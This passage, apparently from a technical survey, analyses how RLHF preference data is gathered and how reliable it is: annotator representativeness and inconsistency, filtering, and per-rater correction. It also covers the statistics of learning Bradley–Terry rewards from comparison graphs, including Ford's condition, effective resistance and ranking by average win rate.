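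Testing the finished model with the same labellers doesn't reveal the bias either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* called this kind of evaluation "perilous", because success shows only that the model fits their judgments.

Whether selecting for agreement is a mistake depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that if annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgment, we would expect the pool to resemble the designers. Representation matters much more if the annotators' judgments are supposed to carry authority because they stand for the public. The paper also distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of people, from a representative one, which contains them in roughly the population's proportions.

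For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the online research platform Prolific. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they drew samples of 300 people matched to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, using quotas to recruit a similar number of people from each world region and balancing the sexes where they could. These quotas make the sample more diverse, but they don't match the distribution of the world's population. The full sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and even the census-matched samples were somewhat skewed.

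Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 scores, or about 46 each. If ρ is 0.05 and the scores are not otherwise correlated, they provide as much information as about 21,000 independent scores, far more than the maximum of 800 from 40 people. But participants wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged the same responses. PRISM is therefore much better for estimating averages over many conversations than for estimating p* for any particular pair.

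A more recent study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), shows how much group differences can matter. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the same two countries and divided them into 22 groups by location, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two unnamed models side by side, and picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and for differences between groups, and reweighted the results to census figures.

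A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28. The average difference was 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Among people aged 18 to 34, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first in the United States and second in the United Kingdom, but among people over 55 it came fifth and tenth. A sample with too many young people would therefore overrate it. But older and younger people may have brought up different topics, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that they would disagree about the same pair of responses. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters, though they have released their data for others to check.

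Some projects still use small, specialised pools of annotators. A few PhD students labelled the data for *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers reward models for text, images and other media. The paper argues that its explicit written criteria leave less room for cultural and individual variation. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to judge whether a response meets a stated criterion, but written criteria don't make the students' choices representative of the public's.

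### How inconsistent annotators are

A representative pool can still give answers that don't reflect settled preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of scores that the same annotator had given to the same or similar material. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. About 20% of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM (136 of 683), and about 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673), where 100 people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were.

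Some of the PRISM ratings are hard to explain as considered opinions. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points. The researchers found 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. They classified 25 of these as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of what a reasonable person could think about each response.

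PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. For three pairs that they considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

For their analysis of consequences, they used another measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. The researchers treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency, because it means that someone rated prompts within a theme more alike than prompts in general.

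People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than people with above-median ratios. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was -0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments rather than simply averaging out.

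The 13.19-point difference is between the two halves of the pool, so if the halves contributed equally, dropping one would move the whole pool's average by only about half as much. In the paper's simulation of majority votes among five annotators, keeping only the more consistent half reversed the labels of 17 prompts compared with using everyone, while keeping only the less consistent half reversed 11. Some reversals would happen with any division of the pool, because a slight change in the average can move prompts across the 50-point threshold if they are already near it.

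A high ratio can also reflect careful judgment rather than inconsistency. Someone who gives a mild privacy question 10 points and a serious invasion of privacy 90 has ratings that vary widely within the theme, while the ratings of someone who gives both 100 don't vary at all. Removing people with high ratios may therefore remove some who distinguish between mild and serious cases. The comparisons of identical or equivalent prompts are better evidence of inconsistency, but they cover far less material.

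### Does filtering clean the data or change the population?

The case for filtering is strongest when annotators answer at random, because random answers pull every proportion towards 0.5 and removing them should bring p_D closer to p*. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. They also report that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in inconsistency, which suggests that a filter wouldn't remove one demographic group wholesale.

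But people with the same demographic traits can have different opinions. If the less consistent PluriHarms annotators really are more permissive, dropping them makes the pool stricter than the population it came from. Filtering annotators changes q in the bias formula, just as selective recruitment does. The 13-point gap could be an error caused by inattention or a real difference in attitude, and the ratings don't show which.

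Common filters make this problem worse because they flag annotators who disagree with others. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these filters on two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers, who answer carelessly or at random to finish quickly. In one dataset, 123 people had judged the safety of AI conversations, and 15% of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers had described their experience of the work, and 19% were spammers.

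The filters often removed honest annotators with unusual opinions. Once they removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, while the filters mostly checked for erratic behaviour. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with others quite often, so a filter based on agreement can keep that person and reject a sincere dissenter.

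Developers sometimes filter much more heavily. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) describes a dataset of judgments about images of clothes. Its developers dropped annotators who failed simple checks, gave the same answer to over 80% of tasks or disagreed with the majority in over 60% of cases. These rules cut the dataset from 1,149,144 to 480,412 annotations. After the developers also removed low-agreement questionnaires, average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550. Dropping people and items with low agreement raises average agreement almost automatically, so the increase isn't evidence that the remaining labels are more accurate. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, leaving out workers who agreed less often with the researchers did not help.

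Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking people against their own earlier answers, and Liu and colleagues recommend the same approach in their work on monitoring annotators. The results of Fleisig and colleagues don't directly refute this proposal. When people can legitimately prefer different responses, agreement with an expert is a poor test, but someone who consistently disagrees with others will still pass a check against their own answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat.

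Self-consistency is a limited test too, because attentive people can contradict themselves when they have only a slight preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks x with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 - p)². This is 0.83 for a type 1 person comparing a with b, where p is 10/11, but only 0.52, close to chance, for someone who slightly prefers x, with p = 0.6. Filtering annotators by self-consistency without accounting for this would remove people who find the two responses about equally good, even though their near-indifference is part of the population's preferences. Repeated items therefore work best as a test of attention when the two responses differ clearly in quality.

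Reliable annotators can also be flagged as unreliable because they labelled too few items. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated a reliability score for each annotator and found that the lowest scores in its larger dataset mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few items. On this evidence, a light filter based on attention checks and repeated items is defensible, but removing half the pool is not, at least until someone shows that the filtered labels predict the population's choices better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting improves a reward model.

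### Correcting each person's ratings

An alternative is to keep everyone and adjust for differences in how they use the scale. Raj's method, PEBS, works with numerical ratings instead of pairwise choices. It starts with a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and predicts person j's rating of a response as

rating = αⱼ × reward + βⱼ.

The offset βⱼ is higher for generous raters, and the slope αⱼ is higher for people who spread their ratings widely.

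Fitting these two numbers separately for each person produces erratic values when someone has given only a few ratings. PEBS therefore moves each person's slope towards the population average, a technique that statisticians call shrinkage. The person's own estimate gets the weight

ω = τ²/(τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of true slopes across people and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. The population average gets the remaining weight, 1 - ω. If τ² and V are equal, the result lies halfway between the two. As a person provides more ratings, V falls and the estimate relies more on that person's own data. PEBS treats the offsets in the same way.

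Raj tested predictions on PRISM ratings held back from the fitting. The typical error was 25.52 points with one line for everybody and 23.33 with PEBS, a reduction of 8.58%. A separate line for each person, without shrinkage, gave an error of 23.73, so most of the gain came from fitting people separately. On PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%. The benefit depends on the underlying reward model. In further tests on another dataset, PEBS made predictions worse with two of three reward models built on Llama-type language models.

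PEBS did not change how often the model predicted the preferred response in a pair, which stayed at 68.34%. It adjusts the shared reward model's scores for each person using a slope and an offset. The offset cancels out when the same person compares two responses, and a positive slope can't change which response scores higher. PEBS can correct for a harsh or generous rater, but it will still predict the wrong choice if someone prefers the response that the shared model scores lower.

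## Which pairs must be compared for a reward to be learned at all?

A dataset has to contain every pair to match the population on every pair. Learning a reward can take far fewer pairs if one Bradley–Terry reward fits everybody, because developers can infer the reward gap between two responses that nobody compared. If a scores 0.5 more than b, and b scores 0.7 more than c, then a scores 1.2 more than c. This inference failed in the three-type population, where no single reward fits. When people disagree, the choice of pairs can also change the ranking itself, because an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks each response by its average win rate against the responses it was compared with, as Halpern and colleagues explain. For now, this section assumes that everyone shares one reward.

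### Why the comparisons must link up

In a comparison graph, each response is a point, and a line joins two points if annotators compared those responses at least once. The graph is connected if we can get from any response to any other along the lines.

Suppose annotators compare a with b and c with d, but never compare across the two groups. The data then give estimates of r(a) - r(b) and r(c) - r(d). Adding 5 to both r(c) and r(d) changes neither difference, so the probabilities of the recorded choices stay the same. The data therefore fit equally well whether c and d are much better than a and b or much worse. Similarly, *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) points out that doubling every strength in one group leaves the probability of the data unchanged. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) note in *Generalized Results for the Existence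 and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data from such a design can settle the order of two items in different groups.

Fitting software may return rewards even when no comparisons connect two groups of responses. If developers add the usual penalty on squared rewards and each response's score is fitted separately, the penalty makes the rewards in each group average zero. Purely because of the penalty, the better of two terrible responses then gets a higher reward than the worse of two excellent ones in the other group.

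RLHF datasets are usually built from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. If every response had its own free score, each prompt would form a separate group, and the comparisons would not determine the offsets between groups. This does no harm in tuning, because a constant added to all the rewards for one prompt cancels out in the rescaling step. It would matter if someone used the rewards to judge whether a model answers medical questions better than legal ones. Annotators could in principle compare responses to different prompts, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that their results extend to such comparisons.

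### Ford's condition

A connected graph is necessary but not sufficient for learning a reward by maximum likelihood, the usual method for finding the best-fitting rewards. Once the zero point is fixed, this method has a single, finite answer if and only if, however we split the responses into two non-empty groups, some response in each group has beaten some response in the other. L. R. Ford published this condition in 1957.

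We can also state Ford's condition using a graph with an arrow from each winner to the response it beat. The condition holds if we can get from any response to any other by following the arrows. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the condition remains necessary and sufficient under other ways of fixing the zero point, such as setting one response's reward to zero or making the rewards average zero.

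The following comparisons connect four responses but fail the condition. Annotators compare a with b twice and c with d twice, and each response wins one of its two comparisons. They also compare b with c three times, and b wins every time. The comparisons a–b, b–c and c–d connect all four responses, but neither c nor d has ever beaten a or b.

The even records within the groups suggest that a and b have equal rewards, as do c and d. The gap between the groups still has to be estimated. If it is 1, the probability that b wins all three comparisons with c is 0.39. With a gap of 3 it is 0.86, and with a gap of 10 it is 0.9999. Any increase in the gap makes the data more probable, so no finite gap fits best. If c had also beaten b once, b's record would be three wins to one, and the best-fitting gap would be ln 3, or about 1.10.

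Ford's condition is enough for the same reason. If each side of every split has at least one win over the other, then moving the two sides' rewards far apart in either direction makes some recorded choice very improbable, so the best fit stays finite.

A ranking by one person can never meet the condition, because its top response never loses. The InstructGPT rankings cover every pair of responses to a prompt, so the comparison graph is complete. But if each response had its own free score, maximum likelihood would have no finite solution for a prompt with a single ranking. The reward model can still learn from such rankings because it uses the same weights to score responses to every prompt.

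Another remedy is to limit the size of the rewards. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that every reward lies between -B and B for some known B, so that a best fit always exists. In the example with four responses, the gap between the groups would then grow until it reached the limit, so its size would reflect B instead of people's preferences. Bong and Rinaldo object that developers often have no good way to know B.

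### How many pairs are enough

With 100 responses, 99 pairs are enough to connect the graph if developers choose them carefully. They need more if they choose pairs at random, because a few responses tend to be left out. According to the standard threshold given in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026), a random graph on m points starts to become connected when it contains about (ln m)/m of all possible lines. For 100 responses, that is 4.6%, or about 230 of the 4,950 pairs.

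The chance that the graph is connected is only about 40% at 230 pairs and reaches 95% at about 365. When the graph is not connected in this range, the cause is nearly always one or two responses that appear in no pair.

A representative dataset needs all 4,950 pairs, whereas learning a reward under the shared-reward assumption can start with less than a tenth of them. But 99 pairs that only just connect the graph can't be used to check that assumption, because when the lines form no loop, some set of rewards will match the observed proportions perfectly, provided no proportion is 0 or 1. In the three-type population, the Bradley–Terry model would perfectly fit a dataset with only the pairs ab and bc. Its wrong prediction for c against a shows up only when the third pair is added, which closes the loop.

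### How errors travel through the graph

Two connected graphs with the same number of comparisons can give reward estimates of very different precision. This is easiest to see by treating the comparison graph as an electrical circuit.

If two responses are compared n times and the first wins each comparison with probability p, the fitted reward gap between them is the logarithm of the observed odds. When n is large, the variance of this gap is about 1/(n × p(1 - p)). For two equally good responses, p(1 - p) is 1/4, so the variance is about 4/n.

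Suppose annotators compare a with b and b with c. We estimate the gap between a and c by adding the other two gaps. The errors are independent, so their variances add, like resistances in series. A separate route from a to c through d gives another independent estimate. The best weighted average of the two estimates has a precision (one divided by the variance) equal to the sum of their precisions, which is also how resistances combine in parallel.

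Each line in the graph can be treated as a resistor whose resistance is the variance from direct comparisons of that pair. The effective resistance between two responses is the resistance of the single resistor that could replace the whole network between them. Han and colleagues prove that, if the graph is well enough connected, the error in the fitted gap between two responses approaches a normal distribution whose variance is this effective resistance.

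If annotators split 400 comparisons equally among all ten pairs of five equally good responses, each pair gets 40 comparisons and has a resistance of 4/40, or 0.1. Any two responses are connected by one direct route with precision 10 and three routes through one other response, each with resistance 0.2 and so precision 5. By symmetry, no current flows between the three intermediate responses, so we can ignore the lines joining them. The total precision is 10 + 3 × 5 = 25, so the variance of the gap is 0.04 and its standard error is 0.2.

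If developers instead arrange the five responses in a chain and compare only neighbours, 100 times each, each link has a resistance of 4/100, or 0.04. The only route between the ends has four links, so its total resistance is 0.16. The standard error of the estimated reward difference between the ends is the square root of that, 0.4, which is twice as large as in the previous design with the same number of comparisons. Reducing it to 0.2 would take four times as many comparisons.

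| Pairs compared | Comparisons of each | Standard error for a compared pair | Largest standard error for any pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Five in a ring | 80 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| One response with each of the others | 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Four in a chain | 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With the tuning strength used earlier, τ = 0.1, an error of 0.2 in the gap makes the ratio of two responses' probabilities wrong by a factor of about 7, and an error of 0.4 makes it wrong by a factor of about 55.

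Indirect routes add more precision as the list of responses grows. With 100 responses and equal numbers of comparisons for all pairs, each pair has one direct route and 98 routes through one other response, each of which provides half as much precision as the direct route. Together they provide 1 + 98/2 = 50 times the precision of the direct comparisons alone. If the responses are about equally good and one reward fits everyone, estimating all the preference probabilities to within 0.05 takes about 190,000 comparisons instead of almost 10 million. This saving depends entirely on the assumption that one reward fits everyone, because most of the evidence about a pair comes from comparisons of other pairs.

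### What the shape of the graph costs

The graph Laplacian, a matrix that represents the comparison graph, helps explain why the third column of the table has the same value in every row. It has a row and a column for each response. The diagonal entry for a response is the number of comparisons it took part in, and the entry for two different responses is minus the number of times annotators compared them. For a chain a–b–c with 100 comparisons of each neighbouring pair, the rows are (100, -100, 0), (-100, 200, -100) and (0, -100, 100).

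Let v be the list of errors in the fitted rewards, one for each response. Then vᵀLv, where L is the Laplacian, is the sum over all recorded comparisons of the squared difference between the two responses' errors. Shah and colleagues divide L by the number of comparisons, N, to get a scaled Laplacian. With this matrix in place of L, the expression gives the average squared error in the reward gap across the comparisons that annotators made.

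Their bounds are minimax, so they give the smallest worst-case error that any estimation method can guarantee. For m responses and N comparisons, the average squared error over compared pairs is of order m/N, whatever the shape of the graph. When the responses are equally good and the sample is large, it is 4(m - 1)/N. With five responses and 400 comparisons, that is 0.04, and its square root is the 0.20 in every row.

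This figure covers only reward gaps between pairs like those in the dataset. A reward model also has to rank responses that were never compared with each other, so Shah and colleagues bound the sum of the squared errors in all m individual rewards. Their upper bound depends heavily on the graph's shape and is proportional to m/(λ₂N), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the scaled Laplacian.

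An eigenvalue near zero means that some pattern of errors can be large in total but barely change the difference in reward within any compared pair. (The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no differences.) In a chain, for example, the error in the fitted rewards can grow slightly from each response to the next, so the difference between neighbours is almost right but the difference between the two ends is far off. With 100 responses, λ₂ is about 2,000 times smaller for a chain than for a graph with every pair. If the graph is disconnected, λ₂ is zero and the bound is infinite.

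| Comparison graph | Worst-case total squared error |
|---|---|
| Every pair | m²/N |
| One response with each of the others (a star) | m²/N |
| Few pairs per response, but no bottleneck (an expander) | m²/N |
| Chain or ring | between m³/N and m⁴/N |
| Two fully compared halves joined by one pair (a barbell) | between m³/N and m⁴/N |

These orders of growth leave out constant factors. No graph can do better than m²/N, or m/N per response on average. So with a good graph, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the number of responses to keep the average error steady. The expander achieves this without comparing every pair. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, errors were lowest when they compared every pair or used a star, and highest for the chain and the barbell.

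The barbell is the most worrying of these for preference data. Suppose developers collect two batches of 50 responses, compare every pair within each batch and link the batches with a single pair. If they spread 39,600 comparisons evenly over the resulting 2,451 pairs, each pair gets about 16. For equally good responses, the standard error of a gap is about 0.1 within a batch but about 0.5 across the batches. All the cross-batch gaps share the error from the linking pair, so if its 16 comparisons favour one side, all 50 responses on that side move up relative to the other batch. If the same number of comparisons were spread evenly over all 4,950 possible pairs, every gap would have a standard error of 0.1. If they were spread evenly along a chain of the same 100 responses, the gap between its ends would have a standard error of about 1.0.

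For chains and barbells, the upper and lower bounds of Shah and colleagues differ by a factor of m. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) studied the case where every compared pair has many comparisons. They proved that the relative error in the estimated strengths scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how unequal the strengths are. With k comparisons of each compared pair, the error for a chain grows as √(m/k), whereas an earlier bound by other researchers had allowed it to grow as m². If the strengths don't differ too widely, the new rate corresponds to m³/N in the table, the more favourable end of the range.

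The results so far mostly assume that the responses are similar in quality. Large differences make comparisons less informative because they shrink p(1 - p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This product is 0.25 when the two strengths are equal, 0.083 when one is ten times the other, and 0.0098 when one is a hundred times the other. In the hundredfold case, a comparison gives about a twenty-fifth as much information about the size of the gap as a comparison of equals.

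Bong and Rinaldo account for this by multiplying each pair's entry in the Laplacian by its value of p(1 - p), which gives the Fisher information matrix. They use it to predict, before anyone collects data, whether the results will satisfy Ford's condition. If the matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue is at least 2(ln m)/N, the condition fails with probability at most 2/√m. Comparing each pair among 100 equally good responses once easily meets this requirement, so the probability of failure is at most 20%. The actual risk is tiny, because a response would have to win or lose about 99 even contests in a row. If the best response were a hundred times as strong as the worst, ten comparisons of each pair would be enough for the same 20% limit.

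When the compared pairs form a chain, a finite solution exists only if each response in every neighbouring pair beats the other at least once. If annotators compare each neighbouring pair in a chain of 100 equally good responses ten times, the same response wins all ten comparisons of a given pair with probability 1/512. There is about an 18% chance that this happens in at least one of the 99 pairs, which leaves no finite solution even though the 990 comparisons connect all the responses.

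### When responses share features

Real reward models compute scores from shared weights instead of learning a separate score for each response. Zhu and colleagues analyse the simpler kind mentioned earlier, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features from a language model: r(x) = θ · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features and θ is the list of weights to be learned.

For a query that pairs x with y, the reward gap is θ · z, where z = φ(x) - φ(y) is the difference between their features. Fitting the weights θ is then an ordinary logistic regression on these differences, as Liu and colleagues point out. Two pairs can now provide evidence about each other even if they have no responses in common. If annotators prefer the more accurate of two answers about history, that is evidence about the weight on accuracy, which also applies to two answers about cooking. So ten thousand pairs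 may be plenty for estimating a few hundred weights, even if annotators compare each pair only once.

What has to be connected is no longer the responses but the directions in which their features differ. Zhu and colleagues describe the directions in a dataset with the covariance of the feature differences,

Σ = (1/N) × (z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + ... + z_N z_Nᵀ),

where zzᵀ is the table of products of every entry of z with every other. For any change v in the weights, vᵀΣv is the average, over the queries, of the squared change in the reward gap.

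The scaled Laplacian is the special case in which each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others. The weight on each feature is then that response's reward. With three responses a, b and c, a query on a and b has z = (1, -1, 0). The table zzᵀ has 1 in the diagonal entries for a and b, -1 in the two entries that pair a with b, and 0 elsewhere. Averaging these tables over all queries gives the Laplacian divided by N.

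If vᵀΣv is zero for some nonzero v, then adding any multiple of v to the weights leaves the reward gap in every query unchanged, so the old and new weights fit the data equally well. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and length, and people care only about accuracy, so θ = (2, 0). In every query, one response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, so z is always (1, 1) and the reward gap is always 2. The weights (0, 2) and (1, 1) give the same gap, so they explain the choices just as well as the true weights. Both differ from θ by a multiple of v = (1, -1).

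The model can go wrong when it has to score a short, accurate answer against a long, inaccurate one. Under the true weights, the accurate answer scores 2 points higher, so people would pick it 88% of the time. A standard penalty on squared weights would choose (1, 1), which rates the two answers as equal. With the weights (0, 2), the model would prefer the inaccurate answer. A million more queries of the original kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a modest number that separate accuracy from length would.

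Some unlearnable directions are harmless. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so comparing them can't reveal its weight, but that weight doesn't affect which scores higher. In language models, features that depend only on the prompt are harmless for the same reason, as long as the reward is only used to choose between responses to the same prompt. An unlearnable direction matters if the responses in each compared pair never differ along it but the responses the tuned model can produce do.

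In practice, directions are more often rare than completely missing. Suppose that in 396 of 400 queries the more accurate response is also longer by the same amount, and that in the other four it is shorter by that amount. If the true weights are close to zero, the standard error of the reward gap is about 0.1 for the common kind of pair and 1.0 for the rare kind. Testing the fitted model on held-out queries from the same source would barely reveal the larger error, because only 1% of them are of the rare kind.

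Ford's condition has a counterpart here. If some set of weights gives the chosen response the higher reward in every query, doubling those weights makes the data more probable, so no finite weights fit best. Such weights always exist when there are no more queries than features and the feature differences are linearly independent. With the 4,096 features of the smaller LLaMA model, some set of weights would match every choice in 4,000 such comparisons, whatever the annotators had chosen. A finite best fit then requires more data or a limit on the weights.

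### How the error depends on the number of features

Zhu and colleagues put a bound on the error in the fitted weights. They assume that the true reward really is a weighted sum of d known features, that no response's list of features is longer than L (as a vector), and that the true weights have length at most B. They also fix the zero point by requiring the weights to add up to zero. Let E be the average squared error in the reward gap over the queries in the dataset, plus λ times the squared length of the error in the weights. Then for any λ above zero, with probability at least 1 - δ,

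E ≤ C × ((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²N) + λB²), where γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(-LB)).

C is an unspecified constant, as in Qiu's theorem. The main term is d/N instead of the m/N in Shah and colleagues' result, so it grows with the number of features and does not depend on the number of responses. Tripling the number of features would require about three times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

The bound weakens quickly as rewards get larger because it depends on γ, the value of p(1 - p) when the reward gap is LB. γ falls from 0.197 when LB is 1 to 0.0066 when LB is 5. Because the bound uses γ squared, the second case needs about 870 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. This is the worst case, so real datasets may do much better.

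The λ term handles directions that the queries don't vary. λ can be zero if Σ has no such directions, or if requiring the weights to sum to zero removes them. Otherwise λ must be positive, and in a missing direction the bound then implies little more than that the true weights have length at most B.

Because E is an average over the dataset's own queries, it can be small while the error on some other pair is large. For a new pair with feature difference z, the error in the reward gap is at most

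√E × √(zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z),

where I is the identity matrix. The second factor is moderate if the queries often vary in the direction of z, and very large if they rarely do. When each response has its own feature, the square of this factor, with λ close to zero, is N times the effective resistance between the two responses, counting each comparison as one unit of conductance. So a rare direction among features does the same damage as a bottleneck in a comparison graph. A model tuned to seek high rewards may well produce responses in those directions, and Zhu and colleagues construct a case where picking the response with the highest fitted reward goes wrong however many comparisons there are.

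They also study splitting rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. The bound has the same form, but N counts rankings instead of pairs. If the annotators' rankings follow the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists, fitting each whole ranking at once gives lower variance in large samples than splitting it.

If developers train the whole network instead of fixing the features, the directions the queries cover change during training. The theorem then no longer guarantees the result, but it is still a guide to what can go wrong.

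### Later improvements

For responses with their own free scores, later work by Bong and Rinaldo removes Shah and colleagues' assumption that rewards have a known limit. Their error bound depends on the reward gaps between responses that annotators compared, not on the gap between the best and worst responses overall. A wide range of quality therefore does less harm if most queries pair responses of similar quality.

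Han and colleagues go further by bounding the error of each gap separately, for all pairs at once. With high probability, and apart from constant factors, the error in the gap between x and y is at most

√(R(x, y) × ln m) + (ln m)²/λ₂,

where R(x, y) is the effective resistance and λ₂ is now the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian before scaling. The first term depends on the pair, and the second on the graph as a whole. The result requires the range of rewards to stay bounded and λ₂ to grow faster than (ln m)² as the number of responses increases. Unlike several earlier results, it doesn't require responses to appear in roughly equal numbers of queries. If developers choose pairs at random with unequal probabilities, all the gaps can be estimated accurately as long as even the least likely pair's probability exceeds the connectivity threshold, (ln m)/m, by more than a further factor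 of ln m.

One of their examples shows why separate bounds are useful. Annotators compare each of two reference responses with 98 others, but they never compare the references with each other or the others among themselves. Suppose all the responses are equally good and annotators make each of these comparisons 100 times. The gap between the references can then be estimated through each of the 98 others, which gives a standard error of about 0.03. The gap between any two of the others can be estimated only through the two references, and its standard error is 0.2. The references are the most precisely estimated pair, although nobody compared them directly. These figures cover only the first term of the bound, and for the two references the second term can be larger.

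Han and colleagues prove that in a well-connected graph, where there are no bottlenecks and annotators compare each pair at most once, the effective resistance R(x, y) is close to 1/n_x + 1/n_y. Here n_x and n_y are the numbers of comparisons that include x and y. The precision of the estimated reward gap between two responses in such a graph therefore depends mostly on how often each was compared, and very little on which responses it was compared with.

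## How does the choice of queries change the reward when people disagree?

When people disagree, the choice of which responses each one is compared against can change which response gets the highest reward. In the three-type population, adding a copy of c to the dataset reverses the order of a and b, even though nobody's preferences have changed. If one reward fits everybody, this choice affects only how precisely developers can estimate it.

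### Why the fit ranks by average win rate

Suppose developers build each query by drawing two alternatives independently, and let w(y) be the probability that a draw produces y. If both draws produce the same alternative, they can discard the query without affecting the argument. The average win rate of x is the probability that it beats an opponent drawn in this way:

B(x) = sum over all y of w(y) × p*(x ≻ y),

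where x beats itself half the time by convention. Suppose also that each alternative has its own free score and that there are enough comparisons for every observed proportion to match the population. Write σ(r(x) - r(y)) for the Bradley–Terry probability that x beats y. Maximum likelihood then chooses the rewards that minimise

-(sum over all x and y of w(x) × w(y) × p*(x ≻ y) × ln σ(r(x) - r(y))).

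At the minimum, the slope with respect to each reward is zero. The slope with respect to r(x) is

w(x) × (sum over all y of w(y) × [σ(r(x) - r(y)) - p*(x ≻ y)]).

The square brackets contain the model's error on one pair, which is the predicted probability that x wins minus the true one. These errors don't have to be zero individually, but their weighted average does. Rearranging gives

B(x) = sum over all y of w(y) × σ(r(x) - r(y)).

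So the fitted rewards reproduce each alternative's average win rate, even if their predictions for every individual pair are wrong. Every alternative faces the same opponents with the same weights, so the right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(x) for each one. An alternative with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher reward.

This is how the Borda count, a voting rule, works. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford, but they all assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the choices. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in close to its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, then applied the result to RLHF when pairs are drawn uniformly at random and the reward is fitted with the usual penalty on large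 values.

Disagreement between people is one kind of "hidden context", a term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The instructions given to annotators are another kind. For example, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons that people judged for helpfulness with others they judged for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both averages over the two standards, much as it averages over people.

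The result depends on drawing the two alternatives independently. If developers mostly compare a with weak alternatives and b with strong ones, a and b no longer share the same function on the right-hand side, and the rewards may not follow the average win rates. Independence is a reasonable assumption when developers sample both responses from the same language model. When w differs between alternatives, developers also have to weight each alternative's penalty by w, or the penalty can change the order.

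If everybody shares one reward, the choice of w, the mix of opponents, can't change the order of responses by average win rate. A response with a higher shared reward has a better chance of winning against every opponent, so its average win rate is higher under any mix. The mix can change the order of two responses only when one does better than the other against some opponents and worse against others.

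### Copying one response reverses the other two

The three-type population has this property, because a does well against b and b does well against c. The table gives each alternative's probability of beating each opponent, followed by its total. Procaccia and colleagues compare these totals before and after adding an exact copy of c.

| Alternative | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Total for a, b and c | Total after copying c |
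|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

With three alternatives and opponents sampled uniformly, a ranks first. Adding a copy of c raises a's total by another 0.45 but b's by another 0.64, so b overtakes a. Every pairwise probability is the same as before, and both datasets can be perfectly representative.

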